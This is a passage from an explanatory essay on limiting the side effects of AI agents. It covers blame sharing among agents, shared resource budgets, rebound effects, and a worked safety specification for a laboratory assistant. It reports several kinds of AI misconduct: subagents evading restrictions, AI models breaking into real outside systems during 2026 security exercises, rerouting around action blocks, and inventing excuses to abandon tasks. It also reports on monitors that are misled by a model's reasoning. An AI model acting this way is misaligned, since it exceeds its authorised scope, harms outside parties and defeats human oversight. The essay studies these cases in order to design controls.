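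Designers could make the agent consider how a backup will affect later tasks. But Arbital points out that an agent that minimises its impact across tasks has a reason to influence its programmers to give it lower-impact tasks.

Armstrong and Levinstein's patch makes each AI indifferent to the others. One way to apply it is to have each AI consider only what happens if the others are off. When either gas alone is enough to cause the harm, this correctly gives each assistant an impact of 100, but when the harm takes both gases, it gives 0.

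Armstrong and Levinstein deliberately use that zero. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and people want to deflect it with a laser. A single low-impact AI would refuse to help aim the laser, because saving the Earth is a very large impact. So they have one AI, Alice, supply the x-coordinate and another, Bob, supply the y-coordinate. Alice cares only about worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds the laser misses anyway, so her coordinate has a low impact and she is willing to supply it. Bob supplies his for the same reason, and with both coordinates the laser hits the asteroid.

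Armstrong and Levinstein argue that this arrangement still stops Alice from escaping or hiding something dangerous in her coordinate, since either would have a large impact even with Bob off. But the penalty doesn't cover outputs that are dangerous only in combination. It gives Alice no reason to avoid producing her half of such a pair, though she has no particular reason to produce it either. They recognise a version of this problem when they try to extend the method. A plan under which nothing happens if the other AI is off, but a nuclear war starts if it is on, counts as low impact because Alice considers only worlds where the other AI is off.

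The method also requires that the AIs can't observe each other. If Alice and Bob were robots in the same room, each would have to act as if the other were off while watching it move, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect their behavior to become undefined. AI laboratory assistants that share a bench and a booking calendar would have the same problem.

### Limits for a whole group

Designers could calculate an agent's impact both with the others on and with them off, and use the larger number. This gives 100 in both valve examples, but it can fail with more than two agents. Suppose 100 assistants each pour a litre of solvent down the drain, and the town's water treatment plant fails at 60 litres. One assistant's litre makes no difference if the other 99 all pour theirs or if none do. It matters only if exactly 59 others pour theirs. The Shapley value assigns each assistant 1% of the failure,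 which could easily fall below a limit on large impacts, so many low-impact agents can still have a large impact together.

A limit on the group works much better here. The designers could give all 100 assistants a shared budget of 59 litres and make each one reserve its litre before pouring, so the sixtieth assistant to ask would be refused. Nobody has to calculate how much of the disaster each assistant would have caused, because the budget limits the total litres poured into the drain.

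The budget has to cover everyone who uses the drain. If two companies each give their assistants 59 litres, the plant can still fail, so the plant's operator should set the total. Habert also looks beyond the individual company when dividing the furnace's emissions, treating steel, coal power and cement as one system because they all belong to the European Union's emissions trading system. Habert sets the shares so that each industry gains or loses the same amount from exchanging by-products. The trading system's cap limits the emissions, so the shares affect only who bears the cost.

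Individual limits are still useful inside a shared budget. Without them, one faulty assistant could use all 59 litres in a morning. But they shouldn't replace the shared budget, because designers may not know how many assistants there will be.

### Copies, subagents and contractors

For a group limit, designers have to decide what belongs to the group. Copies are the easiest case, since they can all draw on the same budget. Subagents, which an AI creates to work for it, are harder. *Tackling the subagent problem* warns that they tend to evade restrictions such as "don't move out of this space", which is close to a designated domain. The original AI can stay in the laboratory while something it built goes elsewhere. Turning off the original may not help either, because its subagents can carry on, as *The subagent problem is really hard* points out.

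Bashir and colleagues mention company accounting for joint ventures as a possible model for sharing training emissions. Under one rule, a company counts emissions in proportion to its ownership. Under the other, it counts the emissions of whatever it controls. The control rule would work badly for subagents. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* shows that an agent can sometimes reduce its impact penalty by building a subagent and giving up some control over it.

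A safer rule would include in an assistant's account the effects of anything it created, instructed or paid for, even after it gives up control. If the assistant hired a contractor, its account would include all the effects of the work it ordered, but not those of the contractor's other jobs. Auditors could find most of these connections by tracing payments and computing accounts. The rule would still depend on a definition of "created", and *Tackling the subagent problem* warns that an AI can exploit any imperfect definition of a subagent by building something just outside it.

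Sometimes two assistants pay for the same experiment. An LCA practitioner would divide its effects between them so that the shares add up to the total. If each assistant has its own limit, the designers could instead count all the effects against each one. Double counting would inflate a national emissions total, but here it only makes the assistants reach their limits sooner, so they may have to turn down useful joint work. Counting a credit twice, however, lets them do more harm than the designers intended, as the missing 1,500 kg in the steel example suggests.

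### Using blame to change behavior

Shares calculated after the samples are ruined can determine who pays but can't restore the samples. Allocation can prevent harm if agents learn their shares in advance and change their plans. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, tested this on robots that cause trouble only together, such as warehouse robots that block a narrow corridor when several carry large shelves through it.

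Each robot first plans its own task. A central monitor then calculates a penalty for the combined plans and divides it according to how much each robot could have reduced it. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the method gives each robot a score

bᵢ = ½(M + R − Rᵢ),

where M is the largest possible penalty, R is the current one, and Rᵢ is the lowest that robot i could have achieved by changing something under its control, such as the size of its shelf. It then divides R in proportion to the scores. Suppose M and R are both 10, and one robot could have reduced the penalty to 4 while the other could have done nothing. Their scores are 8 and 5, so they get 6.2 and 3.8 points of blame. The second robot therefore gets more than a third of the blame for something it couldn't change. The robots then plan again with these penalties included.

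In a test with two real robots, the share of harmful states they encountered fell from 40% to 10%. A simpler method, based on the difference each robot could make, lowered it only to 39%. The floor plan made some harmful states unavoidable. In simulations with 25 robots, changing only some of the robots' plans often reduced the harm considerably.

These robots cooperate, and the monitor already has information on which combinations are harmful. Rustagi and Saisubramanian also put the robots' tasks ahead of avoiding side effects, so a robot that can't finish its task well without blocking the corridor will block it. The penalties make harm less likely but don't cap it. A rule that only two large shelves may enter the corridor at once would cap the harm, even if nobody divided the blame.

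Rules like that work only if somebody recognises the dangerous combination beforehand. If one assistant orders half the ingredients of a toxic gas and another orders the rest, each order may look harmless and fit within the assistant's budget. The purchasing system would have to check all the assistants' orders together, including those placed through contractors.

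## Rebound effects and permitted consequences

A purchasing system can check everything the assistants order, but not how people respond to the assistants' work. If the assistants make drug tests cheaper, the laboratory's managers may decide to run more of them, and the laboratory may end up using almost as much electricity as before. This is a rebound effect, in which people respond to an improvement by using more, which cancels part of the expected saving. Rebound effects are a problem for any designated domain, because an assistant can do exactly what people asked, without leaving the laboratory, and still change what happens elsewhere.

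### Measuring what is lost

The usual measure is

rebound = 1 − (actual saving / expected saving).

Suppose the laboratory runs 100 tests a month at 1 kWh each, and an assistant finds a way to halve the energy per test. The expected saving is 50 kWh a month, but the actual saving depends on how many tests the managers then order.

| Tests per month | Energy used | Actual saving | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
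| 100 | 50 kWh | 50 kWh | 0% |
| 160 | 80 kWh | 20 kWh | 60% |
| 200 | 100 kWh | 0 kWh | 100% |
| 240 | 120 kWh | −20 kWh | 140% |

In the last row, the laboratory uses more energy than it did before the improvement. Economists call this Jevons' paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the nineteenth century that coal consumption rose as industries used coal more efficiently.

The rebound in the table equals the growth in the number of tests, but only because the energy per test fell by exactly half. If it falls by a fraction s and the number of tests grows by a fraction g, the extra tests use (1 − s)g of the original energy. Dividing that by the expected saving, s, gives

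rebound = g(1 − s)/s.

Running more tests can easily cancel a small saving per test. A 20% saving disappears if the laboratory runs 25% more tests, while a 90% saving disappears only if it runs ten times as many.

### Direct, indirect and economy-wide rebound

*From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025) applies the idea to AI. A direct rebound occurs when an improvement makes a product cheaper and people use more of it, as the laboratory's managers did. An indirect rebound occurs when people spend the savings on something else, as drivers of fuel-efficient cars may do when they buy flights. If the laboratory runs 160 tests and spends its savings on a freezer that uses 15 kWh a month, only 5 kWh of the expected 50 kWh saving remains, and the total rebound is 90%.

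An economy-wide rebound occurs when an improvement changes what whole industries produce. It can be especially large for technologies with many uses, such as the steam engine, electricity and perhaps AI. It is the hardest kind of rebound to estimate, because an analyst has to work out what the economy would have looked like without the technology.

People can also respond to savings other than money. A robot vacuum cleaner saves its owner time, and the effect on emissions depends on whether the owner spends that time reading or driving to the shops. Luccioni and colleagues cite a study of Google Maps users in which AI-assisted navigation cut emissions by an average of 3.4%. By the formula above, about 3.5% more driving would cancel a saving of that size. Luccioni and colleagues contrast the study with early work suggesting that automating tasks at home and at work increases resource use overall.

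The paper uses "rebound" more broadly than the formula does. As an example of an economy-wide rebound, it gives AI companies' long-term contracts for renewable electricity, which help developers finance new wind and solar farms. This is a side effect of AI's growth, possibly a good one, but not a lost saving. Anyone comparing "rebound" figures from different studies has to check which meaning each study uses.

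### Why estimates disagree

As evidence of direct rebound in AI, Luccioni and colleagues point out that NVIDIA shipped 3.7 million AI processors in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, even though the processors had become more efficient. Data centres have also become more efficient while using more energy. These facts show that efficiency gains did not reduce total use, but not how much of the growth those gains caused, since companies might have bought more processors anyway because the models had become more useful.

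The same uncertainty affects the laboratory. Suppose the number of tests rose from 100 to 160, but would have reached 140 without the improvement. At the old 1 kWh per test, those 140 tests would have used 140 kWh, so halving the energy per test should have saved 70 kWh. The laboratory actually used 80 kWh, saving 60 kWh, so the rebound was 14%. An analyst who assumed the number of tests would have stayed at 100 would calculate a 60% rebound from the same electricity bills.

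Estimates also depend on which responses the analyst includes and how long the study lasts. A study of one laboratory over one month would miss the freezer, while an analyst studying every laboratory over ten years would have to separate the effect of cheaper tests from everything else that changed. Companies could help by disclosing where they use AI, but they often treat this as a trade secret. Luccioni and colleagues don't give a percentage for any kind of AI rebound.

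Forecasts based on past growth can also be too high. In the early 2000s, some analysts predicted a surge in computing's energy use that never came, partly because they underestimated improvements in data centres. Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge this and accept the economist Steve Sorrell's criticism that Jevons' paradox oversimplifies how efficiency, economic growth and behaviour affect each other. They therefore argue that nobody should assume efficiency will reduce AI's total resource use, which is easier to defend than a claim that efficiency must increase it.

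### How a functional unit hides rebound

Standard LCA misses rebound because it fixes the amount of service before comparing two products. ETSI requires analysts to use the same functional unit when they compare an AI system with an alternative. With one drug test as the unit, the laboratory's improvement looks like a 50% saving in every row of the table, including the last.

An e-reader's footprint per book can be misleading, because it can fall while the reader's total footprint rises. One assessment that Luccioni and colleagues cite found that an Amazon Kindle causes as much carbon dioxide to be emitted as 115 printed books. Suppose someone who would have bought 50 printed books buys a Kindle and reads 230 books on it. If we ignore the electricity, the footprint per book is half that of a printed book, but the reader's total footprint is 2.3 times what it would have been.

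The service itself can also change. The language model DeepSeek-R1 took relatively little energy to train, but it uses more energy per query because it writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) adds that the same ChatGPT query could have a different impact on a different date. "One answered query" may therefore refer to different amounts of work before and after an update.

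### Extending the account to what users do

The ITU, a UN agency, already had a standard that gave guidance on the footprint of digital products and the immediate effects of using them, but Ericsson noted in 2022 that standards for rebound were still lacking. The ITU tried to fill this gap with *Enabling the Net Zero transition* (2022), a standard usually known as L.1480.

Orange's *Recommendation L.1480 quantifies all usage-related CO2 impacts including the rebound effect* explains the method with help from two employees who worked on the standard. The analyst compares two scenarios over the same period, one with the digital product and one without it (or with its predecessor), and adds up three kinds of effect. For software that lets employees work from home, with invented numbers per employee per year, the calculation could look like this:

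| Order of effect | Example | Change in emissions |
|---|---|---|
| First | Making and running the computers and networks | +40 kg |
| Second | Less commuting | −500 kg |
| Higher | Some employees work from a second home and drive there | +200 kg |
| Total | | −260 kg |

An analyst who stopped at the second order would report a saving of 460 kg. Companies have an incentive to stop there, so L.1480 defines three depths of assessment and restricts which results they can publicise. The results must come from the deepest assessment, which covers every order, and must pass an outside review. Orange contrasts this with a 2015 industry report, which found that digital technology could save about ten tonnes of emissions elsewhere for each tonne it produced. Critics suspected that the report had chosen favourable cases and had not observed what users did.

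L.1480 doesn't make these responses easier to predict. ITU allows assessments before, during and after a product's use, but an analyst can't observe a rebound before it happens. Even afterwards, the scenario without the product is still an estimate, as in any consequential study. ETSI, whose guidance on AI builds on L.1480, tells analysts to base a historical comparison on users' observed habits before those users had the AI, and to show that they haven't picked convenient cases. It also advises monitoring higher-order effects over time, since AI changes quickly and its effects on society could be large.

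ITU's *Enabling the Net Zero transition* (2025), the current revision, covers products used across a company, a city, a country or the world. The guidance for AI excludes national and global totals, so it leaves out the level at which an economy-wide rebound would be easiest to see. AIOTI's *GHG impact assessment of vertical/cross-domains use cases* (2025) already applies the revised method to sensors on wind turbine bolts, automated factory inspection and electric ferries, and lists higher-order effects for each. These uses are much easier to assess than a general-purpose AI model because they are narrow and have known customers.

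### Netting benefits against harms

Many studies go further and weigh AI's environmental benefits against its harms. Cook, Jacob and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Counting Carbon*, reviewed the methods behind such studies and identified principles that most of them share. When they recalculated a published case study to follow those principles, the result changed greatly and proved highly sensitive to choices of method. They concluded that current methods don't capture AI's effects, especially the indirect ones, accurately enough to inform decisions about its environmental impact.

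A modest error in one estimate can turn a net saving into a net increase when the saving is a small difference between two large numbers. Suppose an AI system causes 900 tonnes of emissions and helps its users avoid 1,000 tonnes, for a net saving of 100 tonnes. If the true amount avoided is 15% lower, or 850 tonnes, the system has added 50 tonnes.

The timing of emissions and reductions also matters. Sterman and Turliuk (2026), in *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, point out that AI's emissions are growing now, while the reductions it makes possible will take time. They call the gap a carbon debt. If a system emits 10 tonnes a year for five years and then saves 10 tonnes a year for the next five, its net emissions over the ten years are zero. But the air held extra carbon dioxide throughout, up to 50 tonnes, and the resulting warming and damage last long after the savings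 have offset the emissions.

*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) recommends separating AI's direct footprint, the effects of each application and the wider consequences, and combining them only in an assessment that states its counterfactual. It argues that the benefits of an application in one sector shouldn't be credited to AI infrastructure in general. The GHG Protocol is considering similarly separate statements for companies.

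### Results that people want

Designers of low-impact AI also have to deal with how people respond when the AI succeeds. Arbital discusses an AI told to paint all cars pink while changing as little else as possible. Car owners will notice the new colour, and whoever gave the instruction presumably wanted them to. But if the AI's impact penalty covers every consequence, the AI has a reason to interfere with people's eyesight so that they don't notice. Such a penalty would also discourage the consequences of curing cancer, such as patients learning that they are well, hospitals losing income, and more people being alive to use resources.

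Exempting everything that follows from completing the task doesn't work either. The AI could use paint made of self-replicating machines, and their spread would count as a consequence of the cars being pink. A cancer cure that replicated and consumed all other life would be exempt for the same reason.

People can easily tell these cases apart by which consequences they like. But designers turned to low impact hoping to avoid a full description of what people like. Arbital therefore looks for a distinction that doesn't depend on values, and considers exempting only the consequences that most ways of completing the task would have. For example, most ways of painting a car pink let people see that it is pink, but few release replicating machines.

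This needs a rule for counting the ways. If the designers think of ten brands of ordinary paint and the AI can think of a million designs for self-replicating paint, a simple count makes self-replication typical. Arbital also gives a case in which typical results aren't good enough. An AI that shuts down a nuclear power station should try to prevent any release of radioactivity, even if most ways of shutting it down would release some.

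A less ambitious solution is to list a few permitted consequences and penalise the rest. For the cancer cure, the list could include patients feeling healthier and a larger population using more resources. The second item permits a rebound in advance, and the rebound can be any size unless somebody sets a numerical limit. The AI might influence the programmers to add items to the list, or look for harmful consequences that they would approve by mistake. The designers should write the list before the AI starts and keep the AI out of any later revision.

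### Exempting the message

Armstrong and Levinstein exempt the AI's output instead of its results. A useful message would normally reveal that the AI was on, and so count as impact. They therefore add a second machine that sends a random message if the AI is off, so that any message O could have come from either. They then compare only worlds in which the same message went out:

R = max |P(V | X, O) − P(V | ¬X, O)|.

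As before, X means that the AI is on, ¬X means that it is off, and V is a list of values describing the world. Suppose the message is "Test compound 17", and the laboratory has a 90% chance of following this advice whether the AI or the random machine sent it. The difference between the two probabilities is zero, so the test doesn't count as impact. Now suppose the AI also breaks into a neighbouring company's computers, which raises the chance that they run at full load from 5% to 95%. The random machine wouldn't have done that, so if this is the only variable in V, R is 0.9.

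The message can still be dangerous, which is why Armstrong and Levinstein call the method an "unsafe output channel". If compound 17 explodes when heated, it would also have exploded if the random machine had recommended it, so R is still zero. The same is true of a letter that persuades a technician to disable an alarm. Every rebound that starts with somebody reading the message is also exempt, however many extra tests the laboratory runs.

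They also propose a narrower exemption, for the consequences of success. Suppose an AI gives stock market advice, and its owners will announce "the AI's advice was good" if they are ten times richer after a year. Its impact is then the difference between the world in which it advised them and they made the announcement, and a world in which a random message led to the same announcement. This lets the AI cause whatever normally follows from getting rich, but it has a reason not to give advice that would also start a war, because a world in which the owners got rich by luck would probably contain no such war.

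The owners must make the announcement a condition of the comparison and not the AI's goal, since an AI with that goal could force them to say the words. Success also mustn't be too unlikely without the AI. In one version, the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks and the owners announce that it outperformed the others, so a random choice would succeed one time in a thousand. Armstrong and Levinstein call the AI a "probability pump" because it makes likely a result that could have happened by luck.

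Repeated success weakens the comparison. If the AI picks the best of a thousand stocks five times in a row, the comparison is with a world where random choices did the same, an event with a probability of one in a million billion. Investors in that world might behave very strangely. Much of the rebound from a good adviser also comes from people learning to rely on it, and their response to one lucky guess is poor evidence of how they would behave after years of good advice.

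### Which human responses to count

A specification can't treat every human decision as a break in the chain of causes, because the assistant could then have any effect it liked by asking a person to act. It also can't make the assistant responsible for everything people do with its results. If the assistant finds that a drug works, doctors should prescribe it, and limiting that response would give the assistant a reason to hide the finding.

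One reasonable rule is to count a response if it draws on a resource that the specification already limits. The managers' 60 extra tests would count because they send solvent down the same drain as before, and its effect on the treatment plant doesn't depend on who ordered the tests. A second rule would count any response that gives the assistant more money, equipment or access. An optimiser has most reason to seek these responses, and managers pleased with cheap tests may well offer them.

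Responses that depend on deception or pressure should count even when they affect neither resources nor access. Auditors can check a claim such as "this test uses half the energy" against a meter. They would find it much harder to decide whether an accurate but one-sided report had manipulated the managers, so this part of the specification would rely on human judgment.

Suppose the assistant publishes its cheaper method and a hundred other laboratories each run a thousand extra tests. A consequential account would include those tests, as it includes the forest cleared because of corn ethanol. But counting them against the assistant would discourage it from publishing anything useful, and exempting them would let a harmful method spread without limit. The designers could require a person to approve the publication after seeing an estimate of how many laboratories might adopt the method. That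 makes a person responsible for the decision, although the estimate may be badly wrong.

### Measuring totals instead of predicting responses

Designers can avoid having to make some of these predictions by limiting total use. If the laboratory may use at most 100 kWh a month for tests, the managers can order no more than 200 of the improved tests. Nobody has to estimate the rebound or, as with the shared budget for the drain, divide the responsibility. The limit also covers responses left out of a consequence tree, as long as they use electricity that passes through the meter.

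AI researchers have proposed measuring totals for a similar reason. *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (2026) argues that making each model efficient isn't enough when many people adapt the same public model. It proposes that developers report energy and water use in a standard form alongside each model. Software would collect the figures, and public dashboards would show the totals. This would reveal growth in energy and water use without limiting it.

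Even without a fixed limit, prices can restrain growth. Luccioni and colleagues note that policies that raise the cost of resources have helped to control some rebound effects. If the improvement cuts the electricity cost of a test from 20 cents to 10, the laboratory could charge its teams an extra 10 cents, and they would have no new financial reason to order more tests. But the laboratory would keep the savings and could spend them on the freezer.

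A total includes only the electricity recorded by the meter. The freezer may be on another meter, and the hundred other laboratories certainly are. If the managers reach their limit, they may also cause leakage by sending the remaining tests to a contractor. A wider total would include more of these effects, but the assistant's contribution would soon become too small to detect. Ten thousand extra kilowatt-hours that would be obvious on a laboratory's bill would not be noticeable in a country's total electricity use.

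Measurement also records use only after it has happened. If somebody reads the meter every four weeks and use can grow by up to 10% a week, an annual rate of use at 80% of the limit at one reading could reach 117% by the next (80 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 117). To act before the rate could pass the limit, the laboratory would have to respond at 68%. If use could double every day, that threshold would be less than a millionth of a percent, so only much more frequent readings or an automatic cut-off would help.

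An automatic cut-off works for electricity because the laboratory can stop using it. The laboratory can't recall a published method or a persuasive letter, so those still need approval beforehand, like any other effect that can reproduce.

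## A worked specification for a laboratory assistant

The laboratory's managers have to write down their rules before the assistant starts work. Mateusz describes the drug-search assistant in enough detail to draft them. Besides running tests, it reads the literature, searches the internet and sets up computer searches for promising compounds. Mateusz warns that it might damage equipment or produce a drug with disastrous consequences, perhaps because it searched too hard and found a compound that merely scores well. The proposal lists safety measures and forbidden abilities but no quantities, so the draft below adds invented ones.

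1. **Purpose and functional unit.** The assistant finds drug candidates and tests them. One unit is one candidate tested on organoids to the laboratory's written standard, with all data saved. The assistant may complete at most 200 units a month. The managers must write a new specification before giving it any other kind of work.
2. **Places and interfaces.** The assistant may operate the test bench, the solvent store and the sample freezers. Apart from its power supply, it has three connections to the outside: a purchasing system that accepts only items from an approved catalogue, a message queue that a person reads before anything leaves, and the drain. It reads papers from a library server that staff fill. Everything else is out of bounds, even if the assistant finds that it can reach it.
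3. **Baseline.** Auditors compare events with what a competent technician would have done, using a forecast that staff write before the assistant acts. They also calculate the difference from the starting state and from inaction. If a planned action is within a limit by one comparison and over it by another, a person decides.
4. **Cutoff.** The damage limit is $100,000 a year inside the building and $10,000 outside it. Auditors may ignore an effect that could do damage of at most 0.025% of the relevant limit, as long as all the ignored effects in a year add up to at most 5% of it. The cutoff doesn't apply to messages, to anything that could injure someone or reproduce, or to anything with no known maximum. These need a person's approval first.
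5. **Joint effects.** Every limit covers the assistant together with its copies and anyone or anything it creates, instructs or pays. The assistant reserves each litre it pours down the drain from a budget that the treatment plant's operator sets for all users. It may book only bench hours that are still free shortly before they begin.
6. **Permitted consequences.** Staff may act on the results and order more tests, up to the monthly limit. A person must approve any publication, any trial in animals or people, and any increase in the assistant's money, equipment or access.
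7. **Monitoring.** The laboratory keeps separate balances for each solvent, for money and for electricity, with the computers on their own meter. Network equipment counts messages independently of the assistant's software. Any traffic on an unlisted connection stops the assistant automatically.
8. **Outside review.** A trustworthy person or a non-AI program checks each experiment before it runs. An auditor who works for neither the laboratory nor its suppliers tests the boundary before the assistant starts and after every change of equipment, inspects the records every three months, and can switch the assistant off.

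The damage limit is lower outside the building because people have less control there, as in the bottom row of the Bounded AI table. The draft is stricter than Mateusz's version because it replaces internet searches with a library that staff have to keep up to date, and this change will slow the assistant down.

### The arithmetic of the cutoff

Suppose the managers had told auditors to ignore any effect of up to 0.1% of the damage limit. For damage inside the building, that is $100. If the assistant had 200 such effects in a year, the ignored damage could reach 200 × $100 = $20,000, or 20% of the limit, even though each effect looked trivial.

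The managers are willing to leave 5% of the limit unexamined, which is $5,000. Dividing this by 200 effects gives a threshold of $25 per effect, or 0.025% of the limit. Outside the building, the same percentages give a total of $500 and a threshold of $2.50.

The lower threshold isn't enough without the cap, because there could be more than 200 effects. A thousand effects of $25 would again bring the ignored damage to $25,000. With the cap, auditors have to investigate the 201st effect of $25. The 5% counts toward the damage limit, so the damage from the effects that auditors investigate can't exceed the other $95,000.

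All of this depends on the maximum damage that the catalogue lists for each item. If the true maximum were three times the listed one for everything the assistant bought, the ignored damage could reach 15% of the limit. The managers therefore need to keep the cap well below the ignored damage they could tolerate.

### What auditors can check, and when

Most clauses combine facts an auditor can establish before the assistant starts, facts the auditor can learn only from the records, and estimates that depend on a model of the world.

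| Clause | Before deployment | Only afterwards | Rests on a model of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | Whether the test standard is precise | How many tests met it | Whether organoids predict effects in patients |
| 2. Interfaces | Which connections are open | Whether the assistant used an unlisted one | Whether the auditor thought of every route |
| 3. Baseline | Who writes the forecast, and when | What happened | What the technician would have done |
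| 4. Cutoff | Whether the software enforces the cap | The running total | The maximum damage per item |
| 5. Joint effects | Whether all copies share one budget | Total use | How much solvent the treatment plant can take |
| 6. Consequences | Who has to approve what | How many extra tests staff ordered | How many laboratories would adopt a published method |
| 7. Monitoring | Whether the meters and the automatic stop work | Whether the balances close | How much electricity normal work needs |
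| 8. Review | Whether the auditor can switch the assistant off | Whether the auditor found problems in time | Whether an approved experiment is safe |

An auditor can do most of the checks in the first column in a few days with ordinary equipment. The last column will always contain some guesses, but the managers can write down which ones they are relying on. Mateusz suggests something similar for an AI that guides a surgical robot. The AI would first try its plan on a digital model of the patient, identify the assumptions the plan depends on, and then test those carefully on the actual patient.

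### Proving that the assistant stays within the rules

Guaranteed Safe AI, the family of approaches related to Bounded AI, has three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The draft's limits, permitted connections and approvals make up a safety specification. The estimates in the table's last column belong to a world model, though it is incomplete and written in ordinary language. The verifier has the weakest match, because it is supposed to prove that the AI meets the specification, while meters and auditors mostly show afterwards whether it did.

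A real proof is possible for some small parts of the system. Let S be the running total of ignored damage, C the cap, and e the maximum damage that the catalogue lists for a new order. The purchasing software follows one rule:

accept the order without investigation only if S + e ≤ C, then add e to S.

S starts at 0, and each accepted order leaves it at C or below, so no sequence of orders can take S past the cap, whatever the assistant is trying to do. The verifier needs no information about how the assistant chooses its orders.

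The proof assumes that the listed maximums are correct and that the assistant can't buy anything by another route. If either assumption is false, the proof is still valid but the damage can exceed the cap. Nobody could prove the same thing about the assistant's messages, because that would take a mathematical model of how people respond to what they read.

### Scope and side effects in OpenAI's Model Spec

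OpenAI's Model Spec guides a model's judgment across millions of situations instead of listing what one system may touch. OpenAI (2025) named controlling side effects and "staying within bounds" among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors. OpenAI says it made the October 2026 update partly because models need good judgment in situations that instructions don't cover.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the two versions and quotes a new rule that models should treat their side effects as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or someone describes it as one. This is a root-level rule, so only the Model Spec itself can set it. Another new rule bars models from getting around a restriction through delegation or indirect action, and the draft's rule on contractors and copies has the same purpose.

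The update also moved the general principle of controlling and communicating side effects from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets this, but reports the opinion of Opus, an AI model, that it makes no practical difference given what users could already do. The change may be reasonable for a personal assistant, because users often know which side effects they can accept. In the laboratory it would be a poor rule, because a technician in a hurry could waive a limit that protects the neighbours. The draft should therefore state that users cannot change limits and that managers can do so only with the outside auditor's agreement.

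Mowshowitz also asks why the rule about simulations mentions only side effects, since direct effects must be real if side effects are. If a model attacks the wrong company because it mistakes that company for its assigned target, the attack is arguably the task itself, not a side effect. The laboratory can avoid this ambiguity by stating in its list of places and interfaces that the boundary applies to every action, even if the assistant concludes it is in a test or simulation.

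### When an isolated system was connected

Events of 2026 help test the draft. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the AI company Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. Each exercise asked a model to retrieve secret data from a fictional target. An outside partner had built the exercises and told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner. The instructions didn't state which systems were in scope. The incidents involved seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours.

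| Model | What happened | Clause that would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a harmful software package, which 15 outside systems installed | The list of interfaces, and approval for anything that can spread |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's | The list of interfaces |
| An internal research model | It broke into an outside system, then stopped when it realised that the system was real | The list of interfaces, and the automatic stop |
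| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into outside systems after it was unable to end its task | The automatic stop, though the draft gives the assistant no way to end a task |

The draft requires a boundary test before deployment, which would have revealed the open connection before any model started. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended. If the test had missed the connection, the network count would have revealed it as soon as a model used it. Auditors usually struggle to say how much traffic or electricity is normal, but an isolated network should have no outside traffic, so a single message is enough to trigger an alert.

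Without such a count, Anthropic had to reconstruct what had happened from transcripts. It first searched about 141,000 of them and found three incidents, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August, it identified a set of transcripts from runs with internet access that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, of which 9.2 million needed a second look, and found no other case as severe. The evaluation organisation METR has since agreed to investigate independently, with access to Anthropic's staff as well as the transcripts. Such an investigation is valuable, but the draft's auditor has to be involved earlier.

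### What a written scope would have changed

Anthropic reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was in scope because it was reachable and had the right name. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A written list of permitted systems might well have prevented this incident.

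Mythos 5 responded differently. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and making it clearer that this was false didn't meaningfully change what it did until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models kept referring to the internet as simulated. By September, the company had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward continuing, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what they wrote about their own beliefs.

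Anthropic also built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were willing in about 30%, but only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the 30% figure may be weak evidence of how they would treat real systems. Still, none of the three models reliably stayed within the stated scope.

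The results suggest three changes to the draft.

The first concerns the functional unit. An assistant that gets credit only for finished tests has a reason to keep trying when a test is impossible within the rules. The managers should let it end any task, and count as one unit a documented report that a test can't be done. Anthropic similarly trains models on impossible tasks that reward them only for accepting failure. It left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and now considers the omission a mistake. Laziness is still a reasonable concern, because in about 19% of the training episodes that Anthropic flagged for biased reasoning in Mythos 5, the model invented an excuse to give up. A technician should therefore repeat a sample of the tests that the assistant reports as impossible.

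Monitoring needs a second change. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads transcripts after the event, and it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that the activity was permitted. When the researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning isn't always better. In the research model's case, the monitor raised an alarm only because the model's reasoning mentioned the harm. The laboratory should run its monitor both with and without the assistant's reasoning, and investigate if either run raises an alarm.

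In the laboratory, the automatic stop should also end the whole task and call a person when an attempt to cross the boundary is blocked. One of Anthropic's existing safeguards checks each action and blocks the dangerous ones, but lets the model continue. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and only 7% of the research model's. In a limited number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally gave up the attack after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action by another route. Anthropic has since introduced monitors that halt a run when a model probes its enclosure or unexpectedly reaches the internet.

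### Small trespasses on the open web

Isolation can't help when a system needs the internet for its work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes less severe behavior in four categories:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
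- using link-shortening services to get around limits in a tool for fetching web pages

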